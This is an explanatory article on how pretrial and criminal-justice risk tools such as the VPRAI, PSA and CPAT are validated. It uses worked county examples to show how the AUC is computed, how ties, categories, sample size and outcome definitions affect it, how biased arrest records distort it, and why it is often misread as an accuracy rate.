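# AUC as the Validation Metric for Pretrial and Criminal-Justice Risk Tools

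## Pretrial risk tools and what it means to validate one

A pretrial risk tool is a fixed set of weighted items, such as past convictions and pending charges, that gives an arrested person a score. Its designers intend the score to rise with the chance that the person, if released before trial, will miss court or be arrested again. Courts in much of the United States use such tools, and prisons use similar ones. A validation tests whether a tool's scores match what people later did. As proof that a tool works, researchers most often cite the area under the ROC curve, or AUC, which measures how well the scores rank people by risk. Interpreting the AUC requires some knowledge of the decision the tool informs and of how the tool turns a person's record into a score.

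### The decision between arrest and trial

After an arrest, a judge or magistrate decides where the person, who has not yet been convicted of the charge, will wait while the case is open. In federal cases, the U.S. Code's *Release or detention of a defendant pending trial* (2024) gives the judge four choices: release the person on a promise to appear or an unsecured bond, on which the person owes money only after breaking its terms; release the person with conditions; detain the person temporarily, for example so that another authority can revoke an earlier release; or detain the person until trial. States also use money bond, or cash bail, which requires someone to pay or pledge a sum before the person can go home. *Pretrial Information Briefing* (Petis, 2026) lists money bond among the main types of release, along with recognizance (the bare promise to appear) and non-monetary conditions.

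Local jails held 450,700 unconvicted people at midyear 2024, or 68 percent of all jail inmates (Zeng, 2026, *Jail Inmates in 2024*). This figure includes some people held for reasons other than a current charge.

Someone other than the judge usually calculates the risk score. In the federal courts, a pretrial services officer gathers and checks information about the defendant, reports it to the judge before the release hearing and recommends release or detention. Officers use a tool called the Pretrial Risk Assessment (PTRA), which they now complete before the judge's decision in about 82 percent of cases, according to *Revising the Pretrial Risk Assessment (PTRA)* (2024) by Valdez Hoffer and Lowenkamp, two researchers at the courts' administrative office. The judge must weigh factors set by statute, including the weight of the evidence, and the PTRA omits some of them. The score therefore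 affects the outcome mainly through the officer's recommendation. Officers don't have to follow the score either. In 2023 they recommended detention in 65.5 percent of cases, and Valdez Hoffer and Lowenkamp describe them as hesitant to rely on the tool.

Many state and county courts use a release matrix, a grid that converts a score into a recommendation, but people in the field disagree about whether it may recommend detention. Virginia's grid, the Praxis, crosses six risk levels with five types of charge, and nine of its 30 cells read "Detain". Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), the project that supports a rival tool called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), rejects this. In *High-Fidelity Implementation of the Public Safety Assessment*, APPR holds that a matrix should only match conditions to people whom the judge is going to release, and that it should not include "Detain"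 because detention is not a condition of release. The Pretrial Justice Institute reported in its *Scan of Pretrial Practices* (2019) that nearly three in four counties with a tool used it to choose between release and detention, and half used it to set money bond. The institute counted both as misuse.

### How a points tool works

The Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument, or VPRAI, is short enough to score by hand. A pretrial officer records eight facts about the defendant as of the arrest, and each fact that counts against the defendant adds points.

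| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Under active supervision, such as probation or parole | 2 |
| Any current charge is a drug, theft or fraud felony | 3 |
| Another charge already pending | 2 |
| At least one adult conviction | 2 |
| Two or more failures to appear | 1 |
| Two or more violent convictions | 1 |
| Unemployed | 1 |
| History of drug abuse | 2 |
| Highest possible total | 14 |

The weights come from data on earlier defendants. According to the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument* (2021), each weight reflects the item's odds ratio, which is roughly how much the odds of any pretrial failure go up when that item is present and the others stay the same. The total score determines the defendant's risk category, which Virginia calls a level. Level 1 is a total of 0 to 2, Level 2 is 3 or 4, Level 3 is 5 or 6, Level 4 is 7 or 8, Level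 5 is 9 or 10, and Level 6 is 11 or more. A cut-off is the score at which one category ends and the next begins.

Someone charged with felony theft who has one old conviction and no job scores 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, which is Level 3. For a non-violent felony at that level, the Praxis recommendation is release with court reminders and a monthly meeting with an officer. Two missed court dates in the past would raise the total to 7 and the level to 4, and the meetings would be every other week. If the charges had included a violent felony or a firearm offence, Level 3 would have been enough for a recommendation to detain.

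Adding up the points loses a good deal of detail. A single misdemeanour conviction from twenty years ago adds the same two points as a recent felony. The drug item also adds two points if the officer judges that past use, excluding alcohol and marijuana, was persistent and chronic. Officers can note mitigating facts and depart from the Praxis, but each agency has to agree with it in at least 85 percent of cases. The judge can still decide otherwise, in which case staff record the judge's reason.

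### The main tools and how widely courts use them

Most tools share this design and differ in their items, in the outcomes they cover and in whether someone has to interview the defendant.

- The CPAT, or Colorado Pretrial Assessment Tool, dates from 2012 and has 12 items. It requires an interview, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Colorado Pretrial Assessment Tool (CPAT)*, a profile from an office of the US Department of Justice.
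- The VPRAI, which the firm Luminosity developed in 2003, also requires an interview. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI)* puts the time needed at about 20 minutes.
- The PTRA has 11 items, and federal pretrial officers have used it since 2010.
- The PSA has nine items, all from official records, and produces separate results for missed court dates, new arrests and new violent arrests, as set out in APPR's *How the PSA Works*.
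- COMPAS is a commercial product from the company Equivant that includes a pretrial assessment, as Law360 reported in *Bail Reform's Surge Puts New Spin On Old Fears Of Bias*.
- PATTERN is for people already in federal prison. The Bureau of Prisons uses it to estimate the risk of a new arrest or a return to custody after release.

In a 2019 Pretrial Justice Institute survey of 89 counties and two independent cities, two out of three counties said they used a pretrial tool. That fraction is rough because the survey was small, and use has changed since. APPR's *Implementing the PSA* lists Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah as having adopted the PSA statewide, and counties were still adopting it in 2026. *Where are PRAI being used*, from the campaigners' database Mapping Pretrial Injustice, lists 11 entire states and 178 other counties using one of a few national tools.

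### Outcomes and base rates

Pretrial tools predict four main outcomes. Failure to appear (FTA) is a recorded missed court date, whatever the reason, though some definitions are narrower. For the PSA, APPR counts a missed hearing only if the court responded with a warrant or something similar. A new arrest is an arrest or charge for a new offence during the follow-up period, and the PSA's version includes a citation or summons. It is a record of what police or prosecutors did, not proof of guilt. Many studies count arrests for violent offences separately. Revocation means a judge has withdrawn the person's release.

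The base rate is the share of the tested group that had a given outcome, and it varies widely by outcome. Valdez Hoffer and Lowenkamp examined 114,827 released federal defendants whose cases opened from fiscal year 2016 on and closed by the end of fiscal year 2022. Of these defendants, 1.64 percent failed to appear or absconded, 1.54 percent were arrested for a violent offence, 8.13 percent had a new arrest of any kind, and 10.72 percent had their release revoked. At least one of these events occurred for 16.53 percent, about ten times the share who failed to appear or absconded.

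It is hard to judge a prediction without knowing the base rate. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *What is Validation* illustrates this with a guide to buying corn seed. If only 10 percent of all seeds would grow, a guide whose picks grow half the time is doing very well, even though that rate sounds no better than a coin toss.

### Setting predictions against outcomes

The simplest way to test a score is to choose a cut-off, treat everyone at or above it as a predicted failure, and compare those predictions with what happened. The PTRA has five risk categories, from I (lowest) to V. Suppose a court treated Categories IV and V as predicting a new arrest. The counts in the following table come from multiplying the published arrest rate in each category by the number of people in it, and are accurate to within a few people.

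| | New arrest | No new arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category IV or V | 3,378 | 18,400 | 21,778 |
| Category I, II or III | 5,964 | 87,085 | 93,049 |
| Total | 9,342 | 105,485 | 114,827 |

These counts give three rates. The true positive rate is the share of people with the outcome who scored at or above the cut-off (3,378 of 9,342, or 36 percent). The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome who scored at or above it (18,400 of 105,485, or 17 percent). Both rates group people by outcome, but a judge at a release hearing has only the score. The more natural figure for the judge is the positive predictive value, the share of people at or above the cut-off who went on to have the outcome (3,378 of 21,778, or 15.5 percent). That is nearly double the base rate, but more than eight in ten people in the two highest categories had no new arrest. Most of the people who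 did have one (5,964) were in the lower three categories.

All three rates depend on the cut-off. Lowering it to include Category III raises the true positive rate from 36 to 70 percent, but it also raises the false positive rate from 17 to 44 percent and lowers the positive predictive value to about 12 percent. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible cut-off, so the AUC does not depend on any one of them.

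The outcome matters as much as the cut-off. If the court had read Categories IV and V as a prediction of a violent arrest, the positive predictive value would have been about 3 percent. With the same people and scores, that is again about twice the base rate, but violent arrests were so rare that about 97 in 100 people at or above the cut-off had none.

Whether the 18,400 people count as mistakes depends on what Category IV or V was supposed to mean. The prediction failed for most of them if it meant "this person will be arrested", but it was almost exactly right if it meant "about 15 in 100 people like this will be arrested". Validating a score includes deciding which of these it is supposed to mean.

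### What a validation study does

To validate a tool, researchers take a group of released people who have scores, or whose records allow scores to be computed afterwards. They use court and police records to find out who had the outcome, then compare the outcomes with the scores. The people in the test should not be the ones whose records set the weights, because a tool tends to fit the group it was built on better than other groups. In an example from the Bureau of Justice Assistance, a developer with records on 1,000 past defendants picks 500 at random to build the tool and keeps the other 500 to test it. A more careful developer repeats this with several different splits and averages the results, since a single split can give a good result by chance. A county that borrows a tool from elsewhere may have no such records. It then has to score people as they come in and wait for their outcomes,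 while using a tool that may suit its population badly.

The people who carry out these studies often have ties to the tool. The federal office that employs Valdez Hoffer and Lowenkamp built the PTRA, oversees the officers who use it and publishes research on its performance. California's court system posts validation studies of four tools on its *Pretrial Release* page. Universities also do some of these studies, such as the University of New Mexico's *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*. A revalidation repeats the test on newer or different people. A 2017 survey of 43 states, the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *National Scan of Policy and Practice in Risk Assessment*, found that 58 percent of the statewide tools that states had bought, for use at any stage from pretrial to parole, had not been validated on the local population.

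A validation can test whether a tool's scores rank people correctly, so that those who had the outcome tend to have higher scores than those who did not. Statisticians call this ranking ability "discrimination", which can be confused with unequal treatment, another concern in this field. The AUC measures it on a scale where 0.5 means no ranking ability and 1.0 means a perfect ranking. A validation can also test calibration, which is whether the stated risks match how often the outcome occurs. If a tool gives a group of people a 40 percent chance of a new arrest, about 40 in every 100 of them should have one.

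A tool can rank defendants correctly by risk but estimate the risks badly, or the reverse. For example, a tool might assign risks of 10, 20 and 40 percent to three groups whose actual rates are 5, 10 and 20 percent. It ranks the groups correctly but doubles every group's risk. Four out of five people a judge detained because of the 40 percent figure would have had no failure if released. A tool that gave every federal defendant an 8.13 percent chance of a new arrest would match the overall rate, but it couldn't distinguish higher-risk defendants from lower-risk ones.

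Calibration is also harder to check than ranking ability because many tools don't provide a probability. The VPRAI's scoring tables convert 6 points into Level 3 without attaching a percentage, so a researcher has to take the failure rates from an earlier group of Level 3 defendants and check whether they still hold. Ranking ability is much easier to report because it requires only the scores and the outcomes. For the same reason, the AUC cannot detect a wrong percentage. Halving every risk in the three-group example would leave the AUC unchanged because the ranking would be the same.

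## Computing the area under the curve and reading the number

### Comparing people two at a time

The AUC depends only on how a tool ranks people, so anyone who has the scores and the outcomes can compute it by comparing pairs of people, one who had the outcome and one who did not. The AUC is the chance that, in a randomly chosen pair, the person with the outcome has the higher score. A pair with equal scores counts as half. *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) instead defines the AUC with ties settled by a coin toss, which has the same effect.

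Suppose a county releases 1,000 defendants and 200 of them fail, meaning they miss a court date or are arrested again. The county's tool has three risk categories.

| Risk category | People | Failed | Did not fail | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 60 | 440 | 12% |
| Medium | 300 | 66 | 234 | 22% |
| High | 200 | 74 | 126 | 37% |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 20% |

Matching each of the 200 people who failed with each of the 800 who did not makes 200 × 800 = 160,000 pairs. The person who failed is in the higher category in three kinds of pair:

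- High against Medium: 74 × 234 = 17,316
- High against Low: 74 × 440 = 32,560
- Medium against Low: 66 × 440 = 29,040

That makes 78,916 pairs in the right order. Both people are in the same category in another 74 × 126 + 66 × 234 + 60 × 440 = 51,168 pairs, which count as half and add 25,584. The remaining 29,916 pairs are in the wrong order and add nothing. The AUC is therefore (78,916 + 25,584) / 160,000 = 104,500 / 160,000, or 0.653.

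Ties make up 32 percent of the pairs here, so the rule for counting them matters a lot. Many authors leave the rule out because ties are usually rare, as *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) points out. *The Misuse of AUC* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick and colleagues, 2023), a critique of how government agencies use the metric, defines AUC as the chance that the person with the outcome scores at least as high as the person without it. Including ties this way makes no difference for a finely graded score, but for the county's three categories it would count every tie as a success and raise the AUC to 0.813. Counting ties as nothing would lower it to 0.493, slightly worse than guessing.

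### The same number as an area

Computing the area under the ROC curve gives the same result. If the county treats only the High category as a predicted failure, the true positive rate is 74/200 = 0.37 and the false positive rate is 126/800 = 0.1575. If it treats Medium and High as predicted failures, the rates are 140/200 = 0.70 and 360/800 = 0.45. With the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis, these are the points (0.1575, 0.37) and (0.45, 0.70). The curve starts at (0, 0), where the county predicts that nobody will fail, and ends at (1, 1), where it predicts that everybody will.

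Joining the four points with straight lines divides the area underneath into three strips, one for each category. The area of a strip is its width times its average height.

| Strip | Width | Average height | Area | The same strip in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.1575 | 0.185 | 0.0291 | 126 × 37 = 4,662 |
| Medium | 0.2925 | 0.535 | 0.1565 | 234 × 107 = 25,038 |
| Low | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.4675 | 440 × 170 = 74,800 |
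| Total | 1 | | 0.6531 | 104,500 |

The last column shows why the two methods have to agree. The Medium strip is 0.2925 wide because 234 of the 800 people who did not fail are rated Medium. Its height rises from 0.37, the share of failures in the High category, to 0.70, the share in High and Medium together. Like the rule for pairs, the average of those two heights counts the 74 High failures in full and the 66 Medium failures at half, which makes 107 out of 200. *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982), the paper that most later work cites for this result, stresses that it holds whatever the distribution of the scores.

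Each point on the straight lines corresponds to a rule the county could use, if some predictions are made at random. If the county predicted failure for everyone in High and a random half of Medium, its expected true positive rate would be 0.535 and its expected false positive rate about 0.304, the midpoint of the line between the two cut-offs. *On the choice of using raw or demographically-corrected scores* (2026) uses random rules of this kind to build the curve for scores with only a few values, and shows that the area can still be read as a chance over pairs.

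### What grouping scores into categories does

A researcher can compute an AUC from a tool's point totals or from its categories. The two figures will usually differ because grouping the points into categories creates ties. Suppose the county's tool had an underlying point score that ranked 60 percent of the 51,168 tied pairs correctly. The AUC would be 0.685 for the points, compared with 0.653 for the categories. If the points ranked only half of the tied pairs correctly, grouping would not change the AUC, and if they ranked fewer than half correctly, grouping would raise it.

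Using fewer categories usually lowers the AUC, even when the people, their records and their outcomes stay the same. The AUC would fall to 0.625 if the county merged Medium and High, and to 0.606 if it merged Low and Medium instead.

Hanley and McNeil show the same effect with medical data. One reader rated 109 CT scans on a five-step scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal", and 51 of the patients turned out to have the disease. Joining the points of the curve with straight lines gave an area of 0.893, while a smooth curve fitted to the same ratings gave 0.911. They attribute the difference to the coarse scale. For a risk tool, the lower figure may be the relevant one, because a judge who sees only "Medium" gets no benefit from the point total's finer ranking. A validation study therefore has to state whether it tested the categories or the point total.

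### How much the AUC could vary by chance

Another 1,000 defendants from the same county would give a slightly different AUC. The standard error measures how much the AUC typically varies from one such group to the next. Treating the 160,000 pairs as independent would give a standard error of only about 0.001. This is too small, because each person who failed appears in 800 pairs, and one unusual defendant among them affects all 800.

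Hanley and McNeil give a formula that allows for this. Write A for the AUC, f for the number of people who failed and n for the number who did not:

SE = √{ [ A(1 − A) + (f − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²) ] / (f × n) }

Q₁ is the chance that two randomly chosen people who failed will both rank above one randomly chosen person who did not. Q₂ is the chance that one randomly chosen person who failed will rank above two randomly chosen people who did not. Both depend on how the scores are distributed, but Hanley and McNeil found that the result changes little from one plausible distribution to another, so they estimate both from the AUC (A) alone, using Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A).

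For the county, A is 0.653, so Q₁ is 0.485, Q₂ is 0.516 and A² is 0.427. The three terms in the square brackets are about 0.2, 11.6 and 71.5. Dividing their sum by 160,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.023. Hanley and McNeil also describe a longer method that calculates Q₁ and Q₂ from the counts in each category, and it gives 0.022. The 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the AUC, from 0.61 to 0.70. Intervals built this way would contain the true AUC in about 95 of every 100 studies.

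The precision depends mostly on the size of the smaller group, which in this field is nearly always the people who failed. If only 20 of the 1,000 defendants had failed and the AUC had still been 0.653, the standard error would be 0.067 and the interval would run from 0.52 to 0.79. That range includes both nearly useless tools and very good ones. Adding people who did not fail would barely help. With 20 failures among 10,000 defendants, the standard error would still be 0.067.

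The correct formula for repeating these calculations is in the 1982 paper. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues reprint it with a mistake in the last term, using the number of people who failed instead of the number who did not. For the county, the misprinted version gives 0.014 instead of 0.023. With only 20 failures, it gives 0.012 instead of 0.067, which wrongly implies that a study becomes more precise by observing fewer failures.

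Detecting a difference between two tools' AUCs takes even more data. Hanley and McNeil calculated that if the true AUCs were 0.70 and 0.75, a study would need 652 people with the outcome and 652 without it for each tool to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, even with a one-sided test. That calculation assumes a separate group for each tool. Scoring the same people with both tools gives a more powerful test but requires a different calculation.

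### Bootstrap intervals

Many researchers now estimate the interval by bootstrapping on a computer instead of using a formula. For the county's AUC, a researcher draws 1,000 defendants at random from the original 1,000, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher computes the AUC of this new group, repeats the procedure perhaps 1,000 times, and sorts the results. Dropping the lowest and highest 2.5 percent leaves a simple 95 percent interval. The method requires no assumption about the shape of the score distribution, and it handles ties automatically.

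Terranova and Ward (2020), in *Colorado Pretrial Assessment Tool Validation Project Final Report*, used 1,000 bootstrap samples to test the CPAT, Colorado's tool. The AUC was 0.54 both for any new arrest and for a new violent arrest. The interval ran from 0.52 to 0.57 for any new arrest, which occurred in 903 of the 3,124 cases, and from 0.45 to 0.63 for a violent arrest, which occurred in only 51. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives about 0.46 to 0.62 for violent arrests, which roughly matches the bootstrap interval. The data on violent arrests are compatible with either a modest ability to rank people or none.

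Both methods measure only the uncertainty that comes from sampling. The interval would not account for court records that missed a fifth of the new arrests, or for a change the following year in the kind of defendants the county released.

### Testing on people the tool has not seen

An AUC can also be too high because the researcher tested the tool on the people whose records shaped it. In the extreme case, a tool would score each of the 1,000 defendants according to what that defendant had already done. Its AUC for those people would be 1.0, but it would be useless for the next thousand. Gottfredson and Gottfredson explain in *Accuracy of Prediction Models*, a review for the National Academies, that a tool's apparent power over the people it was built on comes partly from patterns that would recur in any similar group and partly from the peculiarities of that group. Researchers cannot separate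 the two using only the data that built the tool. A simple confidence interval, such as one from a bootstrap that only resamples those people and rescores them with the finished tool, does not reveal the inflation.

The usual remedy is to hold back some of the records for testing, as the Bureau of Justice Assistance describes. Gottfredson and Gottfredson point out that this leaves fewer people to build the tool on, which makes the weights less stable. Some researchers prefer to build the tool on all the records and test it while it is in use. Gottfredson and Gottfredson would accept that for fairly harmless decisions, but they object when liberty is at stake and the tool is likely to predict poorly, which they describe as the usual situation in criminal justice.

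### From radar to radiology to criminology

Engineers developed ROC analysis in the 1940s to study radar, where an operator had to decide whether a blip was an aircraft or noise. Psychologists then used it in experiments on perception. In 1966 Green and Swets showed that the area under the curve equals the chance that an observer given one signal and one burst of noise will pick out the signal. In 1975 Bamber connected the area with the Wilcoxon or Mann–Whitney statistic, which was already used to test whether one group tends to have higher values than another. Hanley and McNeil brought these results together for radiologists, who wanted to compare new kinds of scanner and had no simple account of what the area meant.

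Criminologists already had the same measure, called the Mean Cost Rating. It came from the statistician Joseph Berkson, who in 1947 proposed comparing a test's "utility", its true positive rate, with its "cost", its false positive rate. Duncan and colleagues introduced his index to criminology in 1952, and in 1978 Lancucki and Tarling wrote in *Relationship Between Mean Cost Rating (MCR) and Kendall's Rank Correlation Coefficient Tau* that it was in extensive use there.

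The Mean Cost Rating is calculated from the area under the ROC curve with its axes swapped. In an appendix to *A Validation and Comparative Evaluation of Four Predictive Devices*, Eaglin and Lombard (1982) average the cost over each step in utility, add up the steps to get the mean cost, double it and subtract the result from 1. For the imaginary county, the mean cost is 0.347, which is 1 minus the AUC, and the rating is 0.306. The rating runs from 0 for a tool with no ranking ability to 1 for a perfect one. For any tool that ranks better than chance, it equals twice the AUC minus 1.

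Eaglin and Lombard compared four tools for sorting people on federal probation by risk. They listed the tools' Mean Cost Ratings so readers could compare them with other studies, but left the ratings out of their own analysis because they doubted the measure was useful for research on prediction. Their report came out in February 1982, two months before Hanley and McNeil's paper. Fergusson, Fifield and Slater had already published the link between the Mean Cost Rating and the AUC in 1977. In 1994, Greene, Hoffman and Beck showed in *Mean Cost Rating (MCR) Is Somers' D* that the rating was also a form of Somers' D, a rank statistic that ordinary software could already compute.

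The AUC reached the field largely through psychiatry. In *Assessing Predictions of Violence*, Mossman (1994) argued that the usual measures of accuracy had muddled the debate over whether clinicians can predict violence, because those measures did not control for base rates. He applied ROC analysis to 58 data sets from 44 studies and concluded that clinicians did substantially better than chance, although past behaviour alone seemed to be a better long-term predictor than their judgement. In *Further Comments on Portraying the Accuracy of Violence Predictions*, published the same year, he criticised two-by-two tables of predictions and outcomes and recommended ROC analysis instead. A later review, *Risk assessment and receiver operating characteristic curves*, calls *Assessing Predictions of Violence* influential and says that most studies of violence prediction tools now rely on the AUC.

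The AUC appealed to Mossman because it does not depend on the base rate. In the imaginary county, if twice as many people had failed in every category and the same 800 had not failed, the base rate would rise from 20 to 33 percent but the AUC would still be 0.653. A researcher can therefore compare tools tested on groups with different failure rates. The drawback is that the AUC does not measure how often people fail. Gottfredson and Gottfredson recommend measures of this kind for judging a tool's general power, and measures that depend on the base rate for judging how it will perform in a particular place.

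Computer scientists adopted the AUC in the 1990s for related reasons. According to Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, the share of correct predictions is misleading when one outcome is rare, and it treats every kind of error as equally bad. They add that researchers dropped much of the earlier statistical care and began to treat a higher AUC as proof of a better model without testing whether the difference could be due to chance.

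### Why an AUC of 0.65 does not mean 65 percent correct

The AUC usually falls between 0.5 and 1, so it looks like a percentage of correct predictions, and both supporters and critics of risk tools have read it that way. Terranova and Ward explain it as the probability that the tool will assign a score "consistent with the actual pretrial outcome". On that reading, the CPAT's AUC of 0.58 for a new arrest or missed court date would mean that the tool scored 58 percent of defendants correctly.

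One person's score can't be called consistent or inconsistent with an outcome until someone chooses a cut-off. In the imaginary county, 12 percent of people in the Low category fail, so a Low defendant who misses court doesn't show that the category was wrong. The AUC also describes pairs with exactly one failure in each, whereas only one in five of the county's defendants fails. Hanley and McNeil warned in 1982 that the area leaves out both the real mix of cases and the relative seriousness of the two kinds of error.

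Some critics make the same mistake in reverse, taking an AUC of 0.65 to mean that a tool mislabels over a third of the people it scores. The county's tool has an AUC of almost exactly 0.65, but the share of people it mislabels depends on the cut-off.

| Who the county predicts will fail | Correct predictions out of 1,000 | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| High only | 748 | 25.2% |
| Medium and High | 580 | 42.0% |
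| Nobody | 800 | 20.0% |

The person who failed is in the higher category in 49 percent of pairs, in the same category in 32 percent and in the lower category in 19 percent, so the tool puts 19 percent of pairs in the wrong order. The critics' "over a third" is 35 percent, which comes from adding half of the ties to the 19 percent. None of the error rates above is 35 percent.

The bottom row of the table also shows why the share of correct predictions is a poor substitute for the AUC. Predicting that nobody will fail is right 80 percent of the time but does not rank people by risk. Gottfredson and Gottfredson give a parole example with the same base rate, in which a tool that is right 78 percent of the time does worse than assuming that everyone will succeed.

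A tool can even have a higher AUC than another and make more wrong predictions. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues construct two rankings of ten people, five of whom have the outcome. The first has an AUC of 0.84 and the second 0.64. With the cut-off in the middle, the first classifies six people correctly and the second classifies eight. The second ranking places one person with the outcome at the bottom and one without it at the top, which puts many pairs in the wrong order but makes only two predictions wrong. In another of their examples, the ranking with the higher AUC still makes more wrong predictions when each ranking has its own best cut-off.

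Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues then make a weaker argument about how accuracy relates to AUC. They conclude that a tool with an AUC of 0.65 could have an accuracy anywhere from 65 to 80 percent. The imaginary county's tool falls below that range when the cut-off is at Medium. Their table of average values also pairs an AUC of 0.65 with an error rate of 15 percent when the base rate is 20 percent. The county has that base rate and almost exactly that AUC, yet no cut-off gets its error rate below 20 percent. The formula behind the table assumes that every pattern of mistakes is equally likely, which isn't true of a tool whose failure rate rises slowly from one category to the next. Their broader point, that nobody can infer an error rate from an AUC, also applies to anyone using their table.

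Percentage differences in AUC can also be misleading. According to Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, the developers of PATTERN, the federal prison tool, called it "15% more predictive" than other tools because its AUCs were about 15 percent higher than the average for several of them. But a tool with no ranking ability already has an AUC of 0.5. An increase from 0.65 to 0.75 is 15 percent when measured from zero, but 67 percent when measured from 0.5, because the tool goes from 0.15 above that baseline to 0.25 above it.

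## Choosing the outcome and the people to test on

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues point out that an AUC depends heavily on the data used in the test, yet people often quote it as a property of the tool alone. Before computing the AUC, a researcher has to decide what counts as a failure, which records to use to identify failures, whose outcomes to include and how long to follow those people. Each of these choices can raise or lower the AUC without any change to the tool.

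### What counts as a failure

*A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* tested the PSA on 22,387 felony cases in New Mexico. A single score combining the tool's missed-court and new-arrest scales had an AUC of 0.668 for missed court dates, 0.643 for new arrests and 0.587 for new violent arrests. The PSA's separate violence scale did better on violent arrests (0.623), but judges see it only as a yes-or-no flag, which had an AUC of 0.571. Rarity alone does not lower the AUC of a tool whose weights were fixed in advance, although the study partly attributes the lower figures for violent arrests to their rarity (4.8 percent of cases).

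Many other tools combine missed court dates and arrests of any kind into one outcome, according to *Making Sense of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, a guide from the criminal defence lawyers' association NACDL. A tool can have a respectable AUC for this combined outcome even if it barely predicts the outcome that would justify detention. Suppose that 20 of the 200 failures in the imaginary county were violent arrests.

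| Risk category | People | Any failure | Violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 60 (12%) | 9 (1.8%) |
| Medium | 300 | 66 (22%) | 6 (2.0%) |
| High | 200 | 74 (37%) | 5 (2.5%) |
| AUC | | 0.653 | 0.533 |

Violent arrests are a tenth of the failures, so they make up a tenth of the pairs used to compute the bundle's AUC. If the tool had ranked those 20 people no better than chance against the 800 who did not fail, the bundle's AUC would still have been 0.647. The gap is smaller for Colorado's CPAT, which has an AUC of 0.58 for the bundle and 0.54 for new arrests alone.

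Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, puts the base rate at 2 to 5 percent for violent felony arrests before trial in most places, and at 20 to 30 percent for arrests of any kind. He notes that many published evaluations use the more common outcomes, which can make a tool look more useful for detention decisions than it is.

*How Much Risk, and Risk of What?* (2026) observes that many studies count new arrests of all severities together. In Bernalillo County, 39 percent of the people with a new arrest faced nothing more serious than a misdemeanour, and half faced a less serious charge than in their original case. Among people with the highest new-arrest score, about 30 percent had a new arrest, but only 18 percent had one for a felony.

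Missed court dates are an equally mixed category. Gouldin, in *Defining Flight Risk*, separates true flight from absconding locally and from absences that place little burden on the court, and argues that risk tools ignore these differences. States also define a missed date differently. According to the R Street Institute's *Addressing Court No-Shows Effectively*, Mississippi and South Dakota count anyone who is absent at the scheduled time, even if they turn up later that day, while Georgia, Nebraska and Oklahoma allow a grace period or excuse some absences.

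Terranova and Slepicka (2025), in *Financial pretrial release and innovations in outcome measurement*, propose separating out missed court dates that led to a formal judicial response. They call these "consequential" and treat the response as a sign that the absence was wilful. Formal responses are easy to find in court records, but this outcome measures the judge's reaction as well as the defendant's intention.

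### Arrests, charges and convictions

Many offences never reach a court record. Police learn of only some, make arrests for some of those, and pass the cases to prosecutors and courts, who drop some more. Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, describe this as a funnel. Researchers cannot observe every offence, so they use an arrest, a charge or a conviction as the outcome instead.

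Unequal policing can distort all three, because it affects both the outcome and the criminal history used to calculate the score. Suppose 1,000 released defendants come from two neighbourhoods where people offend at the same rate, but police in one make three times as many arrests.

| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
|---|---|---|
| Released defendants | 500 | 500 |
| Commit a new offence | 100 | 100 |
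| Have a new arrest | 60 | 20 |
| Have a new conviction | 30 | 10 |

Suppose also that everyone in the first neighbourhood has a higher score than everyone in the second, because past policing left them with longer records. The tool's AUC is only 0.5 for offending, but it is 0.64 for new arrests, about what the PSA achieved in Bernalillo County, and 0.63 for convictions. Switching to convictions hardly helps, because courts can convict only people the police bring to them. A conviction is better evidence of guilt than an arrest, but it also depends on plea bargaining and may come after the study has ended.

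Zilka and colleagues tried to measure the effect with real records. They rebuilt scores on four tools, including parts of the PSA and the VPRAI, for 10,000 people with arrest records in Harris County, Texas, and used national surveys to estimate how many offences had not led to an arrest. Black people scored 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points higher than white people with similar arrest records, but 4.5 to 11 points higher than white people with similar estimated offending. These estimates depend on applying national arrest rates to a single county.

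Heavy policing can also make people who would not offend look riskier. Pollanen models a tool that counts ten recorded risk markers, such as past arrests. The false positive rate is 1.1 percent when each marker appears in 15 percent of people who would not commit a violent offence. If more policing raises that share to 35 percent, it rises to 14.8 percent, even though nobody's behaviour changes.

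Some researchers count only arrests for violent offences, on the view that police have less discretion over them. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) tested this on about 3.5 million violent incidents recorded by police in 16 states. Within states, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates for murder and rape, but they generally arrested white offenders more often for robbery and assault, largely because police made arrests less often in jurisdictions where more of the offenders were Black. The bias in arrest data can therefore run in either direction and varies by place and offence.

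A researcher who doesn't know which offences went unrecorded can still calculate how much they might change the AUC. If 40 of the 800 people in the imaginary county who seemed to succeed had in fact offended, the true AUC would be 0.58 if all 40 were in the Low category and 0.72 if all were in High. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) derive limits of this kind in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*. For white defendants scored with COMPAS, the observed AUC is 0.69, but the true AUC could be from 0.63 to 0.76, or from 0.51 to 0.84 if more offending goes unrecorded. The extremes are unlikely, but a researcher cannot rule them out from the data alone.

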